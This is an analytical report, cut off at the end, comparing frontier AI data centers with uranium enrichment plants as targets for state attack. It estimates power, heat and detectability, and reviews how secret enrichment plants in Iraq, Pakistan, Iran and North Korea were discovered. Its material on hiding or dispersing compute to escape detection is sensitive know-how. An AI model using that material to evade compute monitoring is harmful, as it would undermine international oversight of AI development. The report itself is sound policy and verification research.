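# Data centers and uranium enrichment plants compared as targets for physical attack

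## What is being compared, and why

A uranium enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium so that it can be used as reactor fuel or, after further enrichment, in a bomb. A frontier AI data center houses the chips on which a company trains and runs its most capable AI models. States have attacked both kinds of site. Israeli aircraft struck an enrichment complex near Natanz, Iran, in 2025, Scientific American reported. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, which according to Georgia Tech was the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. This report compares the two to assess whether a state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project by force would face an easier or harder task than the states that struck enrichment plants.

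Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, brought the idea to a wide audience in 2023 with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called on governments to enforce a ban on large training runs and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Sastry and colleagues compared computing power with uranium in an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang applied the comparison to military strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that rival states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

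### What an enrichment plant does

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split to release energy in a reactor or a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need at least 90%, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by only 1.27%. The plant processes the uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride.

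Gaseous diffusion, the older method, forces this gas through porous barriers. Molecules that carry the lighter isotope move a little faster and get through a little more often, so the gas on the far side is slightly richer in that isotope. Each pass enriches the gas so little that a plant needs some 1,400 stages in a row to reach 3 to 4%, and every stage has its own compressor and a heat exchanger to remove the heat of compression. Running them took a great deal of electricity. At Tricastin in France, the diffusion plant used most of the output of the four-reactor power station beside it, and by one estimate enrichment took 7% of all US electricity at the height of the Cold War.

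A centrifuge spins the gas inside a tall, narrow rotor at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall and the lighter ones collect near the center, while a circulating flow carries enriched gas to one end and depleted gas to the other. A centrifuge separates the gas far better than a diffusion stage does, so 10 to 20 stages are enough. Each machine handles very little gas, so each stage needs many of them side by side, and rows of them fill the centrifuge hall. The last American diffusion plant closed in 2013, and every plant now in operation uses centrifuges.

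Engineers measure a plant's output in separative work units, or SWU. Despite the name, this is not work in the physicist's sense, as Energy Education's *Separative work unit* explains: the unit is a kilogram, and it expresses effort. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and splits it into P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of depleted "tails". If f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, then:

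separative work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as a batch gets purer in either one, so the sum measures how much more separated the isotopes are in the outputs than in the input. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% uranium-235 takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kilograms of natural uranium if the tails contain 0.25%. Lowering the tails to 0.20% raises the work to 8.9 SWU but reduces the natural uranium needed to 9.4 kilograms.

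A diffusion plant uses 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, roughly fifty times as much as a modern centrifuge plant, which uses about 50. The switch to centrifuges has therefore made secret enrichment plants much harder to find by their electricity use.

Enrichment is also a sensitive technology because a plant that makes only reactor fuel already does most of the work needed to make bomb material. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material. The mass left to process shrinks as enrichment rises, so going from reactor grade to weapons grade takes relatively little additional work.

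### What a training cluster contains

A training cluster is a large set of AI chips, networked so that they can train one model together. A standard Nvidia rack of these chips is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer by Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs such sites. A rack of ordinary processors draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, by the figures in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Blown air can't remove an AI rack's heat from so small a space, so in modern AI data centers a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large cooling equipment outside the building then releases the heat to the atmosphere. These data centers also need a power supply on the scale of a city's, backup generators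 and a few thousand construction workers, which puts them among the largest infrastructure projects ever built.

Training and serving users are different jobs, though the same chips can do both. In training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, pool their results and adjust a single set of numbers, the model weights. They repeat these steps for weeks or, in frontier runs, months, and a frontier run occupies a large fraction of a company's computing power (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Serving, or inference, means running copies of the finished weights to answer requests. Users' requests are independent of one another, so a company can spread this work over many buildings, and distance adds little to the response time. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while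 a model writing 100 words a second takes ten seconds to produce a 1,000-word answer.

Training once dominated spending on computing power. Inference and continuing research now appear to take a growing share, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A building full of AI chips is therefore less and less likely to be used only for training.

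Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 as the unit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, then divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the peak speed of one H100. The result is an upper limit, because actual output also depends on the network and the software. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading site of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and projected 1.4 million for the leading site of 2026.

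Power figures for data centers refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electricity for the servers, network and storage alone, while facility power is the electricity for the whole site, including cooling and lighting. Epoch AI assumes that at peak, facility power is 1.2 times IT power for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. For example, at an early stage of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas, Epoch AI recorded 206 megawatts of IT power, 288 megawatts of facility power and about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Both power figures are capacities. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

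### What makes a site a good target

Writers who compare AI with uranium match up different parts. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium, as a dangerous material to keep out of the wrong hands. Belfield likens the training run to enrichment and the chips to the uranium that goes in. Both comparisons are meant for export controls and inspections, and they suit that purpose. For an attack, it is more useful to compare the chips to the centrifuges, because both are the machines that do the work, and the model weights to the enriched uranium, because both are the product.

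Seen this way, four tests decide how good a target either site makes:

- Can outsiders find it?
- Can they tell from outside what it is for?
- Can the owner harden or disperse it?
- Does destroying it stop the program?

Epoch AI argues that the cooling systems of gigawatt-scale data centers make their location hard to hide, and that the popular comparison with the secret Manhattan Project is "somewhat inapt" for that reason. This applies to the largest sites, but a state that feared attack might not build that way. The more important question is therefore how small or well hidden a cluster could be and still matter.

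Knowing where a facility is does not tell an attacker what it is used for. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a weapon, and the same chips can train a frontier model or answer homework questions. With data centers, it is also hard to tell who the users are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many are available remotely through cloud services. An attacker who guesses wrong would damage a rival's economy or a neutral company's business without stopping the weapons or AI project it meant to hit.

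Owners can respond to the threat of attack by hardening a site (burial, reinforcement, air defense) or by dispersing the work across several sites so that losing one matters less. Enrichment is easier to disperse in this respect, because partly enriched uranium can be shipped between plants in steel cylinders and the plants don't have to be synchronized. Chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, so long distances and slow links between sites hinder training, at least with the usual methods.

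The last test is the hardest to judge, because a program consists of more than its buildings. Enriched uranium and the people who know how to build centrifuges may survive an attack on the enrichment hall. Model weights are even easier to save, because they are a file that can be copied to another country. The machines, however, would be expensive to replace. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT capacity costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Belfield adds that each of the dual-use goods under international nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Rebuilding could therefore be very slow for a state whose suppliers refuse to sell, while a state on good terms with them would mostly have to pay and wait for its orders to be filled.

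Passing one test does not make up for failing another. For example, a data center visible from orbit is still a poor target if the model weights are stored elsewhere and another cluster can take over the work.

### The evidence and how far to trust it

Analysts can calculate how much power a given amount of enrichment or computing needs, and from that how much heat a site must shed. These calculations are the most transparent evidence available, but their accuracy depends on their assumptions. An analyst who assumed that a centrifuge plant used gaseous diffusion would expect it to use about fifty times as much electricity as it does.

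Some states have hidden enrichment plants, and outsiders have found them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear inspections have worked. An earlier inspection system, which concentrated on facilities that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each case, someone discovered the weapons program, or the state gave it up, before it produced a weapon. The stronger system that followed has no known major failures, though a plant that nobody ever found would not appear in the record.

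The richest public sources on data centers are open catalogs, which analysts compile from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its catalog covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The missing capacity probably differs from the rest, because most of the listed sites are in the United States and coverage is weakest for small facilities and places where governments do not publish permits. The catalog also lists a user for only 71 of 96 sites, and some of those entries carry labels such as "likely" or "speculative".

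Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them. They acknowledge that this number rests on a single open analysis. It used software to find data centers in satellite images, and the software missed all four sites in the sample below 10 megawatts. This is weak evidence for a threshold. Intelligence agencies may well detect more than the software did, though a determined owner could make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten list concealment among the topics that researchers have barely investigated.

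Engineering studies of hardening show what an owner could build underground, but not what an owner would pay for or wait for. The evidence on dispersal includes experiments that split a training run between sites. Few researchers can afford to run these at anything near frontier scale, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one.

Damage reports are the most direct evidence available for the last test, but most come from governments and companies with a stake in how bad the damage looks. Satellite images also show a hole in a roof more clearly than the condition of the machines below it. Early assessments deserve particular caution because any recovery time they give is a forecast.

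Strategic argument has to address whether a state would order such an attack and how the other side would respond, because none of this evidence can. It depends on assumptions about how leaders would act under pressure in a kind of crisis with little precedent. Many of the people who make these arguments also want governments to adopt a particular policy.

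## Power, heat and size by calculation

An analyst can estimate an enrichment plant's electricity use without seeing the plant, from its output and its enrichment method:

average power in kilowatts = SWU per year × kilowatt-hours per SWU ÷ 8,760

The divisor is the number of hours in a year. Centrifuges run continuously for about 25 years, and operators can't simply stop and restart them, according to the World Nuclear Association. The average is therefore close to the plant's load at any moment.

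### Power

Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, has four enrichment plants with a combined capacity of 17.9 million SWU a year, an average of about 4.5 million each. Modern centrifuges use 40 to 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At the higher rate, a plant of average size uses 225 million kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 26 megawatts (MW). A diffusion plant with the same output would need about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) at 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU. A lecture from World Nuclear University (2025) gives a figure of up to 3,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion plants, which would raise the result to 1.5 GW.

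The old diffusion plant at Tricastin provides a check on the formula. Its capacity was 10.8 million SWU a year, and at 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU it would have drawn just under 3 GW when running at full capacity. The four reactors beside it could produce 3.66 GW, so the result fits the historical record that the plant used most of their output. The centrifuge plant that replaced it has a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year and needs only about 43 MW.

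A plant that enriches uranium for weapons can be far smaller than any of these. The reference case in Kemp (2008), *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released*, is a secret centrifuge plant that makes enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon a year. That takes about 4,700 SWU, roughly a thousandth of a Urenco plant's output. With modern centrifuges, the plant would need only 27 kilowatts of power.

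A state building its first plant would probably have less efficient centrifuges. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) assumes 1,000 centrifuges of an older Pakistani design, which together produce about 5,000 SWU a year and draw 200 kilowatts. That is 350 kilowatt-hours per SWU, seven times the modern rate. The whole plant would still draw only about as much power as two racks of Nvidia's AI chips.

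For AI clusters, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. The largest real sites are close to this, with 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026. The 96 sites in the catalog have 19.6 GW of facility power and 15.1 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 130 MW in all. The largest campus in the catalog, an Amazon site for Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power, which implies about 1.35 GW for the whole site.

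| Facility | Output or size | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Small centrifuge plant, older machines | 5,000 SWU a year | 0.2 MW |
| AI cluster | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 13 MW |
| Commercial centrifuge plant | 4.5 million SWU a year | 26 MW |
| AI cluster | 100,000 H100s | 130 MW |
| All the world's enrichment plants | 62.9 million SWU a year | 360 MW |
| Commercial diffusion plant | 4.5 million SWU a year | 1,200 MW |
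| Largest AI campus | 818,000 H100-equivalents | 1,350 MW |

The enrichment figures are averages, while the AI figures are facility power at full capacity. Since data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, the largest campus probably averages 0.8 to 1.1 GW, a little less than the diffusion plant. The figure for the world's enrichment plants is the modern centrifuge rate multiplied by the World Nuclear Association's estimate of global capacity in 2025. It is less than the 473 MW of IT power at the fifth-largest AI site.

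### Heat and floor area

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, because neither kind of site stores much energy or sends much out in another form. In a chip, the current heats the circuits it passes through, and the signals that leave through network cables carry a negligible share of the energy. In a centrifuge plant, the motors keep the rotors at a constant speed against friction and drag, which produce heat. Separating isotopes stores only a tiny amount of energy. In theory, less than half a kilojoule would fully separate a kilogram of natural uranium, while a modern plant uses 180,000 kilojoules for each SWU. The electricity that runs the cooling pumps and fans also becomes heat. A site that draws 130 MW therefore has to get rid of about 130 MW of heat, however efficient its chips are.

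How noticeable the heat is depends partly on how concentrated it is. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, similar to an average food service business, and conclude that infrared imaging cannot pick out such a plant. Diffusion plants use about 10,000 watts per square meter. Koopmanschap and Barten's cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, so it uses about 5,000 watts per square meter, half as much as a diffusion plant and about thirty times as much as a centrifuge plant.

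Satellite images confirm that diffusion plants are easy to see. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) examines two thermal images of the Portsmouth diffusion plant in Ohio, taken in 1991 and 1994. Each pixel covered an area 120 meters square, yet the three main buildings stood out clearly. Bernstein estimated that the machinery kept the roofs at least 5°C warmer than the air in summer and usually 10 to 15°C warmer. Wind blurred the 1991 image, and Bernstein did not think thermal images reliable enough to use alone. A centrifuge plant of equal capacity would have filled one pixel at most, so the method was essentially limited to diffusion plants.

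Floor areas are less certain than power. The main buildings at Portsmouth cover 11 to 13 hectares each. Bernstein put the roof area of a centrifuge plant at about a tenth of that of a diffusion plant with the same capacity. However, dividing the 26 MW of a commercial centrifuge plant by Wood and colleagues' 160 watts per square meter gives 16 hectares, which is no smaller than the same method gives for a diffusion plant. The area depends heavily on how much each centrifuge produces. European centrifuges produce 40 to 100 SWU a year each, compared with 5 for those in Habib's example. If each also took up half a square meter, a commercial plant would need only 2 to 6 hectares.

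An AI cluster with the same 26 MW would fit in about half a hectare at Koopmanschap and Barten's density. The largest campus would need around 20 hectares of building, not counting the cooling and power equipment outside. Many warehouses and factories are as big as either, so floor area alone does little to identify a site. An observer can learn more from the heat, and analysts can also estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment.

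### Kemp's argument about small plants

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, has made the best-known case that states can no longer count on finding enrichment plants. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Kemp also argues that a secret centrifuge program would be enormously difficult to detect. If so, controls on technology won't be enough, and governments will have to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

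*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of diffusion and centrifuge plants. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 12,000 workers at its peak and 44 acres (18 hectares) under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would have fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Habib's estimate of 500 square meters and 200 kilowatts for a centrifuge plant supports the comparison.

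Such a plant lacks other signatures besides heat. Wood and colleagues point out that it can occupy an ordinary industrial building and that, because most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, air leaks in instead of gas leaking out. The little gas that does escape is undetectable more than a few kilometers away, so it does little to help find a plant whose location is unknown. In a 2008 paper, Kemp therefore suggested looking instead for the plants that convert uranium into the gas centrifuges need. He later proposed a network of cheap air sensors across a country, in an interview for MIT News' *Explained*, but existing detectors were not sensitive enough.

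In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more optimistic about detection. He accepts that centrifuge programs are relatively stealthy but argues that states have found them in other ways. The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold the same centrifuge parts to several countries, and intelligence agencies could look for those purchases. Montgomery also argues that centrifuge halls give off detectable heat, and he credits that heat with the probable discovery of a secret plant at Kangson in North Korea.

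The point about purchases is stronger than the one about heat. Researchers identified Kangson as an enrichment plant in 2018, but 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) rejected that identification. Kangson's main building covers about 5,500 to 6,000 square meters, more than ten times the area of Habib's plant. At Wood and colleagues' typical density, it would use a little under 1 MW. Even a clear heat signal there would therefore not mean that anyone could spot a 200-kilowatt plant.

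Foreign purchases can reveal an enrichment program of any size, but Kemp argues that a program doesn't need them. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states in Kemp's study built enrichment plants without outside help. He agrees that outsiders are unlikely to detect a small plant remotely.

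Kemp accepts that such programs might be found in other ways. In the *Explained* interview, Kemp says producing bomb material is a major operation that needs people and time, which gives spies and informants a chance. Kemp also says the best insights into Iran's program came from traditional intelligence. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp adds that a state still has to know how to run a research program, which was an obstacle for Libya and possibly Iraq. The calculations support Kemp's narrower claim that power and heat won't reveal a small centrifuge plant.

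### Whether the contrast will last

The switch from diffusion to centrifuges sharply cut the power needed for enrichment, and something similar could happen to AI. More efficient chips do the same calculations with less electricity, and better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Meanwhile, companies keep building larger clusters.

So far, clusters have grown much faster than their energy efficiency has improved. The leading site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024. By late November 2026 the leading site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had 1.11 million, according to Epoch AI. That is an elevenfold increase in about two and a half years, or roughly 2.7-fold a year. Colossus 2 has an IT power of 946 MW, compared with about 100 MW for the 2024 site, assuming one kilowatt per H100.

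Chip efficiency has affected power demand much less than growth has. Excluding Amazon's campus, Colossus 2 and the next two largest sites by computing power need 0.81 to 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Amazon's campus, which relies on the company's own chips, needs 1.27. The choice of chip can therefore raise the power needed for a given peak speed by about half, while growth raised the leading site's power almost tenfold.

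Better algorithms may matter more, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Suppose a capability takes a 1 GW cluster today. If the computing power it requires halves every year, a 10 MW cluster will be enough in about six and a half years, even if chips don't improve. If the requirement falls threefold a year, this will take about four years, and if it falls tenfold a year, it will take two. Koopmanschap and Barten expect both better algorithms and better hardware to shrink the facilities that matter, but don't estimate how fast.

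The answer also depends on which capability worries the attacker. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for international agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If a run lasts 100 days and the chips average a third of their peak 8-bit speed, 10²⁷ operations need about 175,000 H100-equivalents and 175 MW of IT power, far more than a commercial centrifuge plant uses. A run of 10²⁵ needs about 1.8 MW, and a run of 10²⁴ needs only 175 kW, slightly less than Habib's bomb-a-year centrifuge plant. The amount of heat an attacker would have to look for therefore varies a thousandfold, depending on which limit the attacker adopts.

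In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. One of their reasons is that several sites might train a model together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, such as those with 5,000 chips. At one kilowatt per chip, a site of that size would need about 5 MW of IT power.

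A bomb needs a certain amount of enriched uranium, and a state's first bomb is no less dangerous because a rival has a larger stockpile. A state racing for AI dominance, however, has to keep up with its rivals, who can run the same better algorithms on larger clusters. A hidden 10 MW cluster that matched today's frontier four years from now would be far behind the frontier by then if the leading clusters were still growing. The sites that matter to an attacker who fears losing the race should therefore stay large and hot for longer than those that matter to an attacker who fears a particular dangerous capability.

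The largest sites cannot keep growing at the recent rate for long. At today's efficiency, four more years of that growth would bring a single campus to more than 50 GW of IT power, almost five times New York City's peak demand. Companies would have to slow down, find much more efficient chips or spread the work over many sites.

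## How secret enrichment plants were discovered

A small centrifuge plant uses little power and gives off little heat, so governments have usually needed a suspicious purchase, an informant or an admission by the owner to find one. They discovered Iraq's enrichment work only as a result of a war. The many satellite photographs of the best-known plants, at Natanz and Fordow in Iran, can make centrifuge halls seem easy to locate in hindsight.

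The table covers six cases. Iraq's program separated uranium with electromagnets, and the other sites used, or probably used, centrifuges. The delay is the time from the start of work until outsiders identified the site or program as enrichment.

| Case | Work began | Outsiders learned of it | What gave it away | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic program | 1982 | Mid-1991 | A defector and postwar inspections | 9 years |
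| Kahuta, Pakistan | 1976 | First clue in late 1976, American acceptance in 1978 | Purchases of parts | Months to 2 years |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | Governments by mid-2002, the public from August 2002 | Satellite images and purchases, then an exile group | 1 to 2 years |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | Public in September 2009, governments earlier | Undisclosed intelligence and satellite images | 3 years at most |
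| Centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, North Korea | April 2009, by North Korea's account | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors | 19 months |
| Kangson, North Korea (disputed) | Early 2000s | Public in 2018 | Satellite images and government sources | About 15 years |

### Iraq

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Iraqi government turned from plutonium to uranium enrichment. Davis and Kay (1992), who served on the inspection teams that went in ten years later, describe this effort in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. In 1982, Iraqi scientists began work on calutrons, which send a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter ions more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different places. The United States had used this method in the Manhattan Project.

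By 1991, Iraq's nuclear program employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. It was building a calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for $2 to 3 billion, and a duplicate in northern Iraq. At full capacity, Tarmiya could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

Foreign analysts missed Iraq's calutron program largely because they weren't looking for such machines, which a postwar CIA assessment calls "antiquated." Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data and needed no export-controlled equipment. They developed the calutrons at Tuwaitha, a research center that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected regularly, but only to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared.

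During the 1991 war, American planners listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. A plane that had been diverted from another mission bombed the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. That convinced the planners that the site was important, but they still didn't know what it was for.

In May 1991, after the Gulf War, a defector fled Iraq while the first UN inspection team was there and described a huge program to enrich uranium electromagnetically. On June 28, inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound, where guards refused to let them in. Some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy, which was carrying calutron parts, and Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq declared its enrichment programs soon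 afterward.

### Pakistan

A. Q. Khan, who had stolen centrifuge designs from Urenco in the Netherlands, took charge of the laboratories at Kahuta in 1976, according to the Nuclear Museum. The first clue reached the British government that December. A West German firm acting for Pakistan had asked a factory in Swindon, England, to supply inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. The factory's managing director suspected they were for centrifuges and said so.

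Michael James, an official at Britain's Department of Energy, was surprised to learn of a possible centrifuge plant from a manufacturer rather than from the intelligence service. But inverters have many industrial uses, and James worried that the government would look silly if the ones ordered turned out to be for a paper mill. A much larger order, worth £2 million, followed in March 1978, supposedly for a textile mill. A British diplomat in Islamabad knew the factory and pointed out that it could not spin cloth.

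American officials took longer to accept the idea. Declassified files in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) show that US analysts expected Pakistan to make a plutonium bomb. A 1974 estimate had called it "highly unlikely" that a country could start a secret centrifuge program without the United States getting some sign of it. An April 1978 CIA study, which apparently did not consider enrichment, concluded that even a crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. US intelligence had made a similar mistake in the early 1960s, when it expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the bomb China tested in 1964 used uranium.

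By October 1978, the State Department had told a senator that Pakistan seemed to be trying to build centrifuges. The American ambassador later recalled confronting Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, in January 1979 with satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the claim "absolutely ridiculous."

*Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Saunders and Pickering 1979), a State Department memo from that month, says that American knowledge of the program came mainly from other countries' intelligence. *Maintain Impediments*, by the historian William Burr, similarly concludes that French and British intelligence was crucial as American officials learned first of the purchases, then of the plant and eventually of Khan's role.

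### Iran

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group said the site was disguised as an anti-desertification project and run through a front company, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). Iran told the IAEA about the plant the next month. When the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited in February 2003, a pilot plant was nearly ready to operate, and Iran was building a much larger one for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

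The exile group had the location right, but it described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel, as Iran Watch's *Iran at a Nuclear Crossroads* recounts. In the fall of 2002, the IAEA used commercial satellite images and information from member states to work out that it was an enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, located the site and bought images of it only after the exile group's announcement.

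Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain near Qom, became public in September 2009. Iran disclosed it in a letter to the IAEA, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their governments already knew of it. Iran told the agency that construction had begun in the second half of 2007, but commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again in 2006.

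American officials said at the time that they had watched the site for several years. They had waited to make an accusation because, early in construction, such a facility could have had several uses.

### North Korea

In November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues to a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. The hosts said that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges and that work had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled international inspectors. Since 2002, American officials had accused North Korea of pursuing enrichment, but the visitors were still astonished. The hall was in a converted building at a site that analysts had long studied in satellite images.

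Kangson's purpose was still disputed in September 2024, when North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un in a centrifuge hall. The IAEA found that the photographs matched the layout of Kangson's main building and a new annex, and by 2025 its director general was calling the site an undeclared enrichment facility. If that is right, outsiders took about 15 years to publicly identify the plant, and their best evidence was the photographs North Korea itself had published.

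### What gave the plants away

Informants were most valuable in Iraq, where the defector could explain what the buildings were for. Davis and Kay write that his testimony made the two calutron plants much easier to understand. Informants can also be wrong, as the exile group was about Natanz, and no government can count on one coming forward.

Purchases can reveal a program before there is a building to photograph. They exposed Kahuta and contributed to American suspicions about Natanz. Pakistan's opponents could also try to block them. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* reports that over three years Washington sent other governments about 300 diplomatic requests to block exports. The US arms control agency credited the resulting controls with delaying the program by two years.

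However, a purchase is a clue only if someone recognizes it. Before the war, Iraq imported special steel, carbon-fiber rotors and machine tools with attachments made for centrifuge work, and Davis and Kay call this a "glaring failure" of export controls. It is also hard to tell from a purchase where the parts will end up.

Inspectors have mostly confirmed what others had found. According to Baker, the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and its own limited information to look for undeclared plants. The teams in Iraq found more because the country had just lost a war and the UN had given the inspectors exceptional powers. They also had intelligence from governments, which the IAEA had previously refused to use.

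Environmental samples have also helped at sites that inspectors already knew about. Inspectors wipe surfaces and analyze the dust for uranium particles, which can reveal past enrichment even after the equipment has gone. This mattered in Iran because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2003) pointed out, Iran had not violated its treaty commitments by keeping quiet about Natanz if no nuclear material had gone through the machines there. Later in 2003, samples from Natanz and from a workshop in Tehran contained highly enriched uranium. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop.

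Satellite images are good at showing construction and much worse at showing its purpose. *Possible Pilot Gas Centrifuge Plant at Sihala, Pakistan* (1979), a declassified report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, describes images of the site going back to 1971. American analysts could see that Pakistan had put up four new buildings and renovated at least three others between September 1977 and January 1979, and they could count the fences, the buses at the gate and the single power line. But they had seen no equipment or any other signature of enrichment, and nothing in the images they describe explains why they suspected a centrifuge plant.

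Images are far more useful once a site's purpose is known. In *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program*, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian used commercial images to identify a building under construction at Kahuta as a likely new centrifuge plant. They had good reason for this interpretation because the building stood on the grounds of laboratories that had enriched uranium for decades.

Electricity and heat were not the first clue in any of the five confirmed cases. They could hardly have been at Yongbyon, where North Korean officials told Hecker that the plant's capacity was 8,000 SWU a year. A plant of that capacity would use only about 320 kilowatts, even at the rate Habib assumed for older centrifuges. Heat may have played a part only at Kangson, if Montgomery is right about how researchers found it.

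Tarmiya is a more surprising example, because its power supply was so large. The site had a 175-megawatt substation, more than a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs, and 132 one-megawatt transformers beside the main building. The power supply helped inspectors recognize a calutron plant, but only once they were inside and could compare it with the layout of the rooms. When the war began, only 8 of the planned 70 separators in the main hall were running, so the plant was probably using a small part of that capacity.

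The analysts who misjudged Tarmiya had seen the site, but they did not expect anyone to build a calutron plant. An attacker searching for a data center would at least know what kind of building to look for.

### Whether governments knew earlier

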